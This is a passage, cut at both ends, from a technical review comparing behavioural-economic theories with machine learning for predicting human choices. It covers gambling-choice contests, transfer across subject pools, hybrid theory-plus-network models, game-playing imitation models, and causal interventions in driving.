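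Entries that used only statistical methods finished near the bottom, although some had fitted the original 90 problems best. According to the final ranking published by Hebrew University, one of them had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points on the original problems and 16 points on the new ones. The winner's errors were 8 and 9 points, respectively. The statistical model was flexible and had few problems to learn from, so it had mostly memorised the answers.

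The organisers of the next contest, in 2018, provided 210 problems to learn from and again kept 60 for the test. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results and scores each model by its equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The table shows three of the 20 entries.

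| Place | Kind of model | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning with BEAST's predictions among its inputs | 23.7 |
| 2 | Based on BEAST, without machine learning | 22.7 |
| 16 | Machine learning without any behavioural theory | 15.2 |

Ho and Griffiths, as mentioned earlier, count this contest as a success for fairly generic machine learning. The winning algorithm was indeed generic, but its inputs were not, and the only entry without behavioural theory predicted significantly worse. The lead over the runner-up was too small to be significant, so the contest does not show that machine learning added anything to BEAST. (The next section explains how to use a theory as an input.)

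The contests also don't favour agent models in particular. Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with prospect theory on the problems that prospect theory was designed for, in which people know all the probabilities and get no feedback. BEAST scored about 15 and the best version of prospect theory about 7. Like an agent model, BEAST assumes that people respond to average payoffs, but it also assumes that they try to avoid options they will probably regret and may not fully believe or understand the description of a gamble.

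### Ten thousand gambles

Neither contest had enough data to test flexible models fairly. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this by collecting choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained models on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest.

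They started from expected utility and relaxed its assumptions one at a time. They used a neural network to find the curve for u that best fitted the data, rather than choosing a formula, and then did the same for the distortion of probabilities. The most flexible model was an unconstrained network that took in both gambles and returned the probability of choosing each. The table gives the share of test problems on which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

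| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned value of money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with a learned value of money and distortion | 82.3% |
| Mixture of two value curves and two distortions, chosen to suit the problem | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Predictions improved most when Peterson and colleagues let the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered. Expected utility and prospect theory both rule this out, so no choice of curves could have closed the gap. The gap is modest in practice, as the unconstrained network correctly predicted the more popular gamble on about one more problem in 30 than expected utility did.

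The ranking also depended on the amount of data. When the researchers trained on about as many problems as earlier experiments had provided, BEAST predicted best, and the unconstrained network overtook it only with more data. The researchers needed about a quarter of the problems, or well over 2,000, to learn a value curve that beat every formula theorists had proposed. This fits the results of the two contests.

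Part of the network's advantage may be peculiar to this dataset. Prospect theory did especially badly on problems where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues compared several datasets and found that people in this one split unusually evenly between clearly better and clearly worse gambles. They suggest that the online participants chose more randomly than people in other studies. A flexible model can learn that randomness as easily as a real feature of how people weigh risks, and it would then predict too many bad choices from more attentive people. Peterson and colleagues found similar results with 1,000 problems and a new group of participants, but that group may have been equally careless.

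### How much a good fit proves

An accuracy of 82% is hard to interpret alone, because nobody knows in advance how predictable people are. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which compares a model's error with two benchmarks:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting that people value every gamble at its average payoff. If the baseline's error is 10, the model's is 7 and the best achievable is 6, the model's completeness is 0.75. The best achievable error is above zero because people give different answers to the same question. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate this error by asking many people each question and using the average answer as the prediction. Outside the laboratory, the same situation rarely recurs, so they usually use the error of a flexible machine-learning model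 instead.

By this measure, simple theories do surprisingly well on some tasks. Studies reviewed by Liang found that economic models were nearly complete at predicting certainty equivalents of gambles with two or three outcomes, and average rates of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models fell far short of machine learning when people didn't know the probabilities, and in the choices between pairs of gambles that Peterson and colleagues studied. Liang says it is still unclear what separates the two groups of tasks. The amount of data may be part of the answer, since a flexible model trained on too little data makes the theory look more complete than it is.

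A theory can also be complete merely because it is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. To measure a theory's restrictiveness, researchers generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each as closely as they can, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit every pattern, and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than the baseline does. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes. It would often have fitted nearly as well if people had behaved quite differently, so its good fit there is weak evidence about how they choose. It rules out more when gambles have more outcomes, so a good fit to those would be better evidence.

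### From one group of people to another

A more demanding test is to fit a model in one setting and use it in another without adjusting it. The model's error in the new setting is its transfer error. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues ran this test in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2023), using data on 44 groups of people (subject pools) from 14 published papers. Thirty of the pools came from one study of 30 countries. Each pool contained between 72 and 8,906 certainty equivalents for gambles with two outcomes.

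The researchers compared expected utility and prospect theory with two standard pattern-based methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts gambles into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $15, and predicts the average response to the training gambles in the same group as the new one. Kernel regression bases its prediction mainly on the training gambles that most resemble the new one.

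Each model was first trained and tested within the same pool. Both pattern-based methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

They then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 possible pairs. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they calculated a normalised transfer error by dividing each model's error on the new pool by the smallest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to that pool directly. A value of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted directly. The 5th percentile was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but the 95th percentile was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the forest. In its worst 5% of transfers, the forest's error was therefore more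 than six times the best achievable, a level that prospect theory's error seldom approached.

These ranges also work as forecasts. If a new pair of pools is drawn in the same way as the old ones, the normalised error has at least an 81% chance of falling within the range. A revised version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) raised this guarantee to 86%. Applying the guarantee to people unlike any in the 44 pools requires further assumptions. The researchers also examined the case where the new pool comes from a different distribution, and prospect theory's worst-case limit was still lower than the forest's.

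Overfitting to quirks of one pool that the next did not share does not seem to be the main reason the forest transferred poorly. Andrews and colleagues tested this with the 30-country study, in which almost everybody had answered questions about the same gambles. When they transferred models from one country to another, the gap between theories and pattern-based methods almost disappeared. Overfitting should have made the forest do badly here too, but it could memorise the average answer for each gamble in one country and repeat it in the next. Differences between the two countries reduced every method's accuracy by about the same amount.

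The theories therefore helped only when the new pool faced different gambles and a model had to extrapolate. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with the two gambles used earlier. Suppose a model is trained only on the fact that people value a 1/2 chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree then predicts $3 for every gamble, even the one that pays $20 with probability 1/10 and $10 otherwise, and so always pays at least $10. Expected utility fitted to the same valuation predicts a little under $11.

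In the revised version, the researchers also pooled data across countries, trained models on one gamble and tested them on another. The theories' advantage was larger than in the original comparison. This is a harsh test because a forest trained on one gamble can only predict the average answer to that gamble, but the results were similar when the models were trained on three or five gambles.

The gap was smaller when the transfer was less extreme. In three of the 44 pools, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the training data came from one of these pools, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in all other cases. The three pools account for 7% of the pairs, so they may explain much of the forest's very high 95th percentile. The gap also narrowed when the researchers trained on three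 pools at once, which gave the forest a wider variety of gambles to learn from.

These results are also more informative about prospect theory than its good fit was, because with free choice of its parameters the theory can match most patterns of answers to two-outcome gambles. But parameters fitted to some gambles determine the theory's predictions for all the others, and those predictions were fairly good. Flexibility therefore can't be the whole difference between prospect theory and the forest. Both can fit a great variety of patterns, but prospect theory relates one gamble to another through prizes and probabilities in roughly the way people do.

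Stronger pattern-based models than random forests and kernel regression now exist, and these two are particularly bad at extrapolation. A forest can't predict any value above the highest answer in its training data. The study's version of kernel regression drifts towards predicting zero as gambles become less like those it was trained on. Each model also had no earlier training and usually learned from a single pool. The study is good evidence that a theory helps when data cover few situations, but it does not show how well a network trained on thousands of varied gambles would have done.

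### Beyond gambles

Evidence from other areas points in the same direction but is thinner. Liang cites research by Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019) on conditional cash transfers, which pay families that meet conditions such as keeping their children in school. Structural economic models, which specify how people make decisions, gave better policy recommendations for new contexts than pattern-based methods. This test is closer to what a government needs than a test on lotteries, because the payment is meant to change behaviour. However, it is a single comparison, and a model can recommend the right policy without predicting individual families especially well.

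An agent model can also fail in an unfamiliar setting. Level-1, a simple model of how people play a game for the first time, assumes that each player expects her opponent to move at random and so picks the action with the highest average payoff. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), whose work Liang reviews, suspected that experimenters had happened to choose games that it predicted well. They trained an algorithm to recognise games on which Level-1 would do badly, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. Level-1 predicted play in these games poorly, although people's choices followed consistent patterns that another model explained better.

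In the same research, Fudenberg and Liang used machine learning to improve the theory. They looked at games where a machine-learning model predicted play correctly and Level-1 did not, and noticed that players seemed to be avoiding risk. In an invented example, action A gives 12, 0 or 0 points depending on the opponent's move, and action B gives 4, 4 or 3. Level-1 predicts A because it has the higher average, but a cautious player would choose B. When the researchers added risk aversion to Level-1, it matched the machine-learning model on the existing games and also predicted play well in other games.

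### Language models as competitors

A language model is trained on text describing far more situations than any single experiment contains, so it may not need to extrapolate as far as a random forest does. Centaur's success with three slot machines, described earlier, goes against Andrews and colleagues' finding, because the psychological model that Centaur beat had been fitted to the two-machine version.

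Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, made a more direct comparison. They collected a large set of one-off choices between lotteries described in words instead of numbers. They then trained GPT-4o, a language model, further on such choices, and it predicted people better than hybrid models that included behavioural theory, the kind of model that had won in 2018. The format may partly explain this, since theories such as prospect theory require numbers, and somebody has to assign a probability to a phrase like "a slim chance". Because GPT-4o had been trained on similar choices, the result is mainly evidence about familiar kinds of choice.

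Language models have less of an advantage on economic decisions outside the laboratory. *HouseholdBench* (2026) uses survey data to test predictions of households' economic outcomes and beliefs in five areas. Language models did not beat XGBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees, overall, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came close. The winners of the 2018 contest used the same type of algorithm as XGBoost. On tasks with numerical data, small language models with further training did better than the leading large ones when the researchers combined 16 of the small models' predictions. As in the studies of gambles, data from the task itself could help more than a larger model's general knowledge.

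Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a way to measure that general knowledge. They calculate how many observations from a task a flexible machine-learning model would need to predict as accurately as a language model that has had no training on the task. If the answer is 5,000, somebody with no data could use the language model in place of a survey of 5,000 people. In a long-running American survey of household incomes, language models could replace a considerable number of observations for some economic variables and far fewer for others. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model that predicts one kind of household decision well will predict another equally well.

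Liang gives a more general reason for caution about unfamiliar choices. A theory's internal logic connects its predictions. If an analyst changes the parameter a in expected utility to fit one gamble, the predictions for all other gambles change too. A language model's answers in one task may have no such link to its answers in another. The model may have learned one from the vast amount that people have written about themselves, but good predictions on familiar tasks are not enough to show that it has. A better test would repeat Andrews and colleagues' experiment with a language model, training it further on some gambles and testing it on very different ones. The test gambles would have to be new, because the model's original training data may include published results for the old ones.

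## Combining the two kinds of model

Hybrid models combine an agent model or a process model with flexible learning from data. They are meant to use the theory to extrapolate from a few observations, while a flexible network learns regularities that the theory leaves out. Their designers have to decide which parts of the model the theory fixes and which the data can change.

### Theories with learned parts

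The strictest design keeps a theory's equation and has a network learn the quantities in it. Peterson and colleagues used it for their versions of expected utility and prospect theory with learned curves, which Liang calls neural expected utility and neural prospect theory. In neural expected utility, a network takes in an amount of money x and returns its value u(x). The program then calculates the expected utility of each gamble, Σ p·u(x), and uses noisy rationality to predict the choice between them. Training adjusts the network for u to reduce the error in these predictions. Neural prospect theory replaces p with π(p) and has a second network learn π.

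The model uses the same curve for every gamble, so if people's choices show that $50 is worth little more to them than $40, it changes its forecast for every gamble that pays $50, including gambles unlike any in the data. But the model can't learn anything the equation rules out, however much data it gets. In both theories the value of one gamble can't depend on what the other offers, which is why the unconstrained network beat them in the comparison described earlier.

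Liang suggests using such models to find out why a theory predicts badly. The theory may be wrong, or the analyst may have measured its components badly, for example by choosing a poor formula for u. If a learned u improves the predictions a lot, the problem was the measurement. If even the best u helps little, the theory needs to change.

A neural network can sometimes measure a variable that theorists had to leave out. Liang describes work by Li and Camerer on a hide-and-seek game in which a hider and a seeker each pick a spot in a picture, and the seeker wins if they pick the same one. In equilibrium, both players would choose every spot equally often, but real seekers win more often than this would predict. Li and Camerer assumed that the least sophisticated players choose spots in proportion to how eye-catching they are, as measured by a computer-vision model, and that the others respond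 to what they expect less sophisticated players to do. This matched people's choices better. The Google Maps model described earlier has a similar structure, with a fixed planner and a partly neural reward function.

Researchers can also start with an unconstrained network and add the theory afterwards. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) covers more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, each played for the first time. A deep network predicted the choices better than the leading theories did. The researchers then modified the network into an interpretable behavioural model. They found that players respond less well, and reason less well about their opponents, in complex games.

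### A theory's predictions as inputs

A looser design gives a learning algorithm the theory's predictions along with the description of the problem. The algorithm can then follow the theory, correct it or ignore it.

In *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), Noti, Levi and colleagues describe an early combined model, which they entered in the 2015 contest to predict choices between gambles. Its inputs included the difference in average payoff, the chance that one gamble would pay more than the other, and the choice predicted by a version of prospect theory. The model came 14th, and all 13 entries ahead of it were variants of BEAST, the process model based on imagined draws from each gamble. Its typical error on new problems was about 11 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST, although the two had fitted the original problems almost equally well.

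The winner of the 2018 contest used BEAST's predictions as an input. Plonsky and colleagues distinguish between "insights", which are single tendencies such as avoiding likely regret, and "foresights", which are a complete model's numerical predictions. They found that removing either kind of input from the winning model made its predictions worse. An algorithm given all the insights could in principle learn how to combine them, but 210 problems were apparently too few for that.

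Plonsky and colleagues also tested what happens when the theory is poor. They fed the predictions of several theories, one at a time, into a random forest and scored the results by the equivalent number of observations, as in the contest. BEAST scored 15.2 alone and 16.8 as an input. Prospect theory with random noise rose from 7.2 to 7.6, and the priority heuristic, which assumes that people compare gambles one feature at a time, rose from 0.6 to 3.7. Machine learning therefore improved on every theory, but the weaker theories still scored far below BEAST. A theory does harm when it fails to separate gambles that people treat differently. A theory that was always exactly backwards would have done no harm, because the forest could learn to reverse it.

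According to *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026), some entrants in the 2015 contest similarly derived predictions from the assumptions of prospect theory and refined them with machine learning, without success. Erev and colleagues blame the assumptions that people believe the description of a gamble and judge each gamble separately. BEAST assumes instead that people doubt the description and do what worked best in similar past situations. Erev helped create BEAST, so he is not a neutral judge, but the contest's ranking supports his explanation.

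The strongest results for this design come from *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), where the 2018 winner is called BEAST-GB. On two large datasets, it predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it had not been trained on, where it beat forecasts that carried over people's choices from another setting. So the earlier finding that an unconstrained network predicts better than BEAST once the network has enough data doesn't hold when machine learning is added to BEAST.

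BEAST-GB is also easier to explain than most machine-learned models. It has 38 inputs, too many for anyone to follow, but in the 2018 contest its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so BEAST's mechanisms usually account for what it predicts. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, by Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, stays closer to the theory. It rewrites BEAST as a smooth function, so that a computer can learn its parameters from data as it would train a neural network.

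### Pre-training on a theory

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used the theory to set the network's starting point. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the human choices from the 2015 contest. The finished network needs only the description of the gambles to make a prediction. The table gives typical errors on that contest's test problems, in percentage points.

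| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 27 |
| BEAST | 10 |
| Winner of the contest | 9 |
| Several algorithms combined, with BEAST's predictions as an input | 8 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | 7 |

The contest's answers were already public by then, and the team tried about 20,000 network settings, so the comparison with entrants who had to predict without seeing the answers is not quite fair. Bourgin and colleagues warn that published test sets tend to become unofficial practice sets.

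They therefore also collected choices on 13,006 new problems and varied how many the network trained on. With about 100 problems, the typical error was 13 percentage points with pre-training and 20 without. With all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, it was 9.7 points either way. Pre-training still reduced computing time, but with that much data the network learned nearly everything it could have learned from BEAST.

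This seems to conflict with the success of BEAST-GB on large datasets. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning can overwrite what a network learned from a theory, whereas a theory used as an input remains available for every prediction. But the two studies also used different algorithms and comparisons. Bourgin and colleagues also drew their training and test problems from the same pool, and a theory should help most when the test problems differ in kind from the training problems.

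### A Bayesian learner, tuned on people

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, use a similar method to model how people learn concepts. Their starting models describe what a person comes to believe but not what the person wants, so they correspond to the belief half of an agent model.

In one of their four tasks, a hidden computer program has produced the numbers 66 and 78, and participants judge which other numbers it is likely to produce. The Bayesian model starts with 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 60 to 80". It drops those that don't include both numbers, and gives more weight to hypotheses that cover few numbers, since these were more likely to produce 66 and 78. It gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05.

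To transfer this model to a network, a computer repeatedly picks a hypothesis, generates numbers from it, and trains the network to predict whether another number belongs. This avoids calculating the Bayesian answer, which would take far too long for many models. After 100,000 rounds, the network's answers correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. Lake and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on people's answers for 178 sets of numbers and kept the version that best predicted people's answers for 26 other sets. Given 66 and 78, the tuned network gave answers mostly consistent with "even numbers", as people did.

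The other tasks were learning logical rules such as "the largest blue object in the set", sorting objects into two categories, and following instructions in an invented language. The table shows how much each simpler model's loss exceeded the hybrid's on answers that none of the models had trained on.

| Task | Bayesian model | Network trained only to copy it | Network trained only on people |
|---|---|---|---|
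| Numbers | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Logical rules | 14% | 11% | 54% |
| Categories | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| Invented language | not calculated | 36% | 381% |

The network in the right-hand column is a weak baseline. It has 30 million parameters and learned from scratch, using data from only 166 people in the last task. A smaller network, or a language model with some general knowledge, might have done better.

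As a control on the number task, Lake and colleagues fine-tuned the Bayesian model itself on the same human answers. Changing only the prior probability of each hypothesis did not help. When they also adjusted which numbers each hypothesis covers, the model closed about four-fifths of the gap to the hybrid, but by then it had more than half a million parameters and was hardly a theory any longer. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from fitting human data flexibly, and the rest came from the network's additional flexibility.

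The most relevant test for new situations used 11 logical concepts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Over five runs, fine-tuning on other concepts improved the log-likelihood of people's answers to these 11 by 482 to 618 points, reducing the loss by 6–8%. Across all the logical concepts, it reduced the loss by 10%, so most of what the network learned about people seems to have carried over. However, the researchers had used the 11 concepts to decide which version of the network to keep, so the test was not completely independent. In the category task, a network fine-tuned on one study predicted participants in another, published six years later, almost as well as a network fine-tuned on the later study's own data.

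The hybrid did not reproduce people's mistakes in the right proportions. In the invented language, 24% of human errors came from translating each word into exactly one symbol, compared with 44% of the hybrid's. On one type of instruction, 23% of human errors came from keeping the words in their original order, compared with 7% of the hybrid's.

Fine-tuning can also erode the structure that was meant to help with new cases. Lake and colleagues' second stage does not require the network to keep reasoning as the Bayesian model does. Bourgin and colleagues guarded against forgetting by fine-tuning in steps a thousand times smaller than those of the original training. The danger seems real, since on new experiments, most of the language models that Oh and Gobet retrained on psychological experiments failed to beat the best model without such training. Those models presumably lost general knowledge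 rather than a theory, but the mechanism would be the same. A network can also learn from a theory that people avoid clearly worse gambles, then lose this when fine-tuned on data from careless participants.

### Imitation and search in chess and Diplomacy

Games allow a direct comparison because they have a known goal, a huge record of human play and very strong planners. A chess engine such as Stockfish is an agent model with an almost perfect planner. The obvious way to make it predict ordinary players is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this on games from the website Lichess. The weakened engines matched the human player's move between a third and two-fifths of the time.

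The team's own program, Maia, predicted roughly half of the moves. It consists of nine networks, each trained on millions of games by players of one skill level, and it does not look ahead. A weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person's. It misses whatever is beyond its search depth and nothing within it, whereas a person may overlook a simple threat and still follow a long plan she knows from other games. Later networks predict moves more accurately than Maia. Maia-2, from 2024, covers all skill levels with one network. Allie, published the same year by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, matches about 56% of moves and also predicts how long a player will think and when she will resign.

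Adding search to an imitation model can improve its predictions, depending on how the two are combined. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left search out because Maia predicted best without it. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues found that search helps if its move choices stay close to the imitating network's. In both chess and Go, the combination predicted human moves better than imitation alone and played better. A network that only imitates tends to miss consequences several moves ahead that good players calculate.

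Jacob and colleagues developed the idea further for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move their armies at the same time and depend on one another's support. A program that learns only by playing against itself may settle on conventions that human players don't share. Their method, called piKL, starts from a policy τ that imitates human players and looks for the policy π with the highest value of

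Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Here Q(a) is again the long-run value of action a. The first sum is the average value of the player's actions. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π strays from τ, and λ sets the penalty for straying. For given values of Q, the best policy is

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ) / Σ τ(a′) exp(Q(a′) / λ)

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is noisy rationality with β = 1/λ. In effect, piKL adds human habits to noisy rationality.

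Suppose human players in some position attack 80% of the time and retreat 20% of the time, but retreating is worth 2 units more. With λ = 4, the predicted chance of a retreat rises from 20% to 29%. With λ = 1 it rises to 65%, and with λ close to zero the player almost always retreats. In Diplomacy, Q depends on what the other players do, so the program repeats the calculation for every player until the policies converge.

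In the version of Diplomacy without conversation, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better. Two copies of Diplodocus, a program that used a later version of piKL, took first and third place by skill rating in a tournament with 62 people. Meta's Cicero added a language model to negotiate with other players and finished in the top tenth of an online league. The tournament and league results measure success at winning, and a player can win without predicting each opponent especially well.

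The formula also shows where the hybrid would fail. If human players choose a move only once in 1,000 times, it must be worth about 6.9λ more than the usual move before the model assigns it a 50% probability. This is sensible if people have a reason to avoid the move, but if a rule change has just made it a good move, players may adopt it sooner than the model predicts.

### Hypotheses from a language model

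In all these designs, somebody has to write down the theory first. A language model can now do some of this work by proposing explanations of what a person is doing, and the system then uses Bayes' rule to weigh them against the evidence.

Jha and colleagues built a system of this kind, called ROTE, around the short programs mentioned earlier. A language model reads a record of someone's movements and writes many Python programs that might have produced them. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so that an occasional wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, each move that one program predicts correctly and another doesn't multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 45. ROTE then runs the most probable programs and averages their predictions.

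Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a network trained by behaviour cloning, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and AutoToM, an automated form of inverse planning. AutoToM also uses a language model to generate hypotheses, but these concern the person's goals and beliefs, and a planner has to work out which actions would follow from each. In a grid world where characters patrolled or moved coloured blocks, ROTE predicted the behaviour of both scripted characters and people more accurately than all three. It was about as accurate as 25 human participants who saw the same movements.

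However, the ten participants in this test acted out ten routines that the researchers had designed, such as patrolling the grid, which suits a method that looks for routines. ROTE beat the human forecasters on the most repetitive routines, but the humans were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol or a plan to move all the pink blocks into a corner. The methods that relied on a language model used small ones, with at most 16 billion parameters. Stronger models might change the ranking, since AutoToM depends on the quality of the goals it receives.

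The clearest advantage of programs is that they can be reused. After observing a scripted character for 20 steps, ROTE could use the same programs to predict the character's actions on a different map. It was less accurate there than on the original map, but still more accurate than its competitors. Predicting many steps ahead also takes little computation, because the computer only has to run the code, whereas AutoToM and the guessing model have to query a language model again for every step.

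More structure did not always help. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues made the language model describe every character as a strict state machine, a list of modes such as "search" and "carry" with fixed rules for switching between them. For the scripted characters, which were state machines, this worked as well as looser instructions. For people, a version that named the modes but left the rest of the code open did better. In a household simulator, where robots run by language models did chores and could see only part of the house, the strict format made predictions significantly worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better because it can handle a wider range of situations.

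Lake and colleagues propose a related use, in which an automated method could search a fine-tuned network for rules that people seem to follow, then add them to the Bayesian model's list of hypotheses. Their present analysis can only describe the network in terms of hypotheses already on the list.

### Letting the data choose

The designs so far settle the mixture of theory and learning in advance. Orseau and colleagues instead keep an agent model and a pattern-based model side by side and let the observed behaviour decide how far to trust each. In their grid world, described at the start, a triangle either heads for one of four balloons (an agent) or follows a table with a move for every context (a device). If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

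P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device))

Suppose that the triangle moves up five times, each time in the same context, and that this is always the best move towards the red balloon and never towards the others. The device model starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. After it has seen "up" n times in this context, it gives "up" a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). For all five moves together this makes

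1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 0.018

The agent model gives each balloon a probability of 1/4 and doesn't know how reliable the triangle is. After n good moves towards a balloon, it gives another good move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the red balloon this makes

1/4 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6) = 0.042

and the other balloons add almost nothing. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.018), or about 0.70. If the five moves had come in five different contexts, the device model would have had to guess every time. Its total would have been only 0.001, and the probability of an agent would have been 0.98.

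The observer can also use these weights to forecast. Suppose the triangle meets a wall for the first time after the five moves in one context. The device model contains no information about walls and gives every move a probability of 0.25. The agent model gives the shortest way round a probability of about 0.85. The weighted average is 0.67, and it would move towards 0.85 if further evidence favoured the agent model.

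Orseau and colleagues compared the models on several paths. The table gives each model's total loss. A lower loss means a better explanation, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower loss.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
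| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The last row shows how a missing assumption can reverse the result. The agent model in that row allows only one goal per path, and its loss is much higher than the device model's. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal change on the way, the agent model's loss fell to 30.3, which is lower than the device model's by a similarly wide margin. Robots that widen their predictions when a person surprises them (described in the next section) rely on a similar comparison between a model's predictions and what happened.

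The result therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer has thought of. Longer lists don't solve this. If "device" covers every possible computer program, it includes programs that contain a goal and a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed length of code for the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against such devices. But nearly everything would then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agent model's planning, so they suggest penalising agents as well. The observer decides how large that second penalty should be.

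## When the machine's own actions change what people do

A self-driving car is part of the traffic it forecasts, so it has to predict how other drivers would respond to a movement it hasn't made yet. A model can forecast ordinary traffic very well and still get these responses wrong.

### Observed and intervened probabilities

Suppose an analyst has recordings of 200 occasions when a driver wanted to change lanes next to another car. Half of the other drivers were courteous and half were pushy. The recordings don't show which were which, but the drivers who wanted to change lanes could often tell from small signs, such as a glance or the other car slowing slightly, so they mostly edged over next to courteous drivers.

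| Driver in the other car | Times a car edged over | Driver yielded | Times a car held back | Driver yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Pushy | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

A pattern-based model fitted to these recordings will learn the figures in the bottom row. Those figures correctly forecast what happens when people change lanes. But a self-driving car that can't detect the small signs will edge over next to whoever is there. Half of those drivers are courteous and half are pushy, so 60% of them will yield. If the car always held back, 30% would yield. Edging over raises the chance of yielding by 30 percentage points, which is half the difference in the recordings. A car that assumed a 78% chance would take too many risks.

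The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(yield | edge) is the observed probability, and P(yield | do(edge)) is the probability when something outside the usual process makes the car edge over. Writing c for the other driver's character,

P(yield | edge) = Σ P(yield | edge, c) P(c | edge)

P(yield | do(edge)) = Σ P(yield | edge, c) P(c)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the two kinds of driver. In the recordings, the decision to edge over depended on the other driver's character and was therefore evidence about it. The do operator removes that dependence, as *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) explains.

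A system can also go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence about facts it can't see. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (2021), opening one of two boxes reveals either a prize or a frog. Suppose a network has learned from people who knew which box held the prize and so usually found it. If the network then opens a box at random and treats its choice like one of theirs, it will predict a prize. The solution is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about the hidden facts. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) applies this to software that helps people with tasks. It allows two explanations for any action, that the user did it or that the system did, so a helpful act by the system doesn't count as evidence of the user's plan.

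### What randomised data add

If the self-driving car chose at random when to edge over, it would do so equally often next to courteous and pushy drivers, and the recordings would show the correct 60% and 30%. The analyst wouldn't need to know who was courteous, or even that courtesy mattered. With randomised data, a pattern-based model can therefore predict the effects of an intervention without a theory of why people respond to it.

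Often the average effect is less useful than knowing whom an action will affect. A treatment-effect model estimates

τ(x) = E[Y | do(act), x] − E[Y | do(don't act), x]

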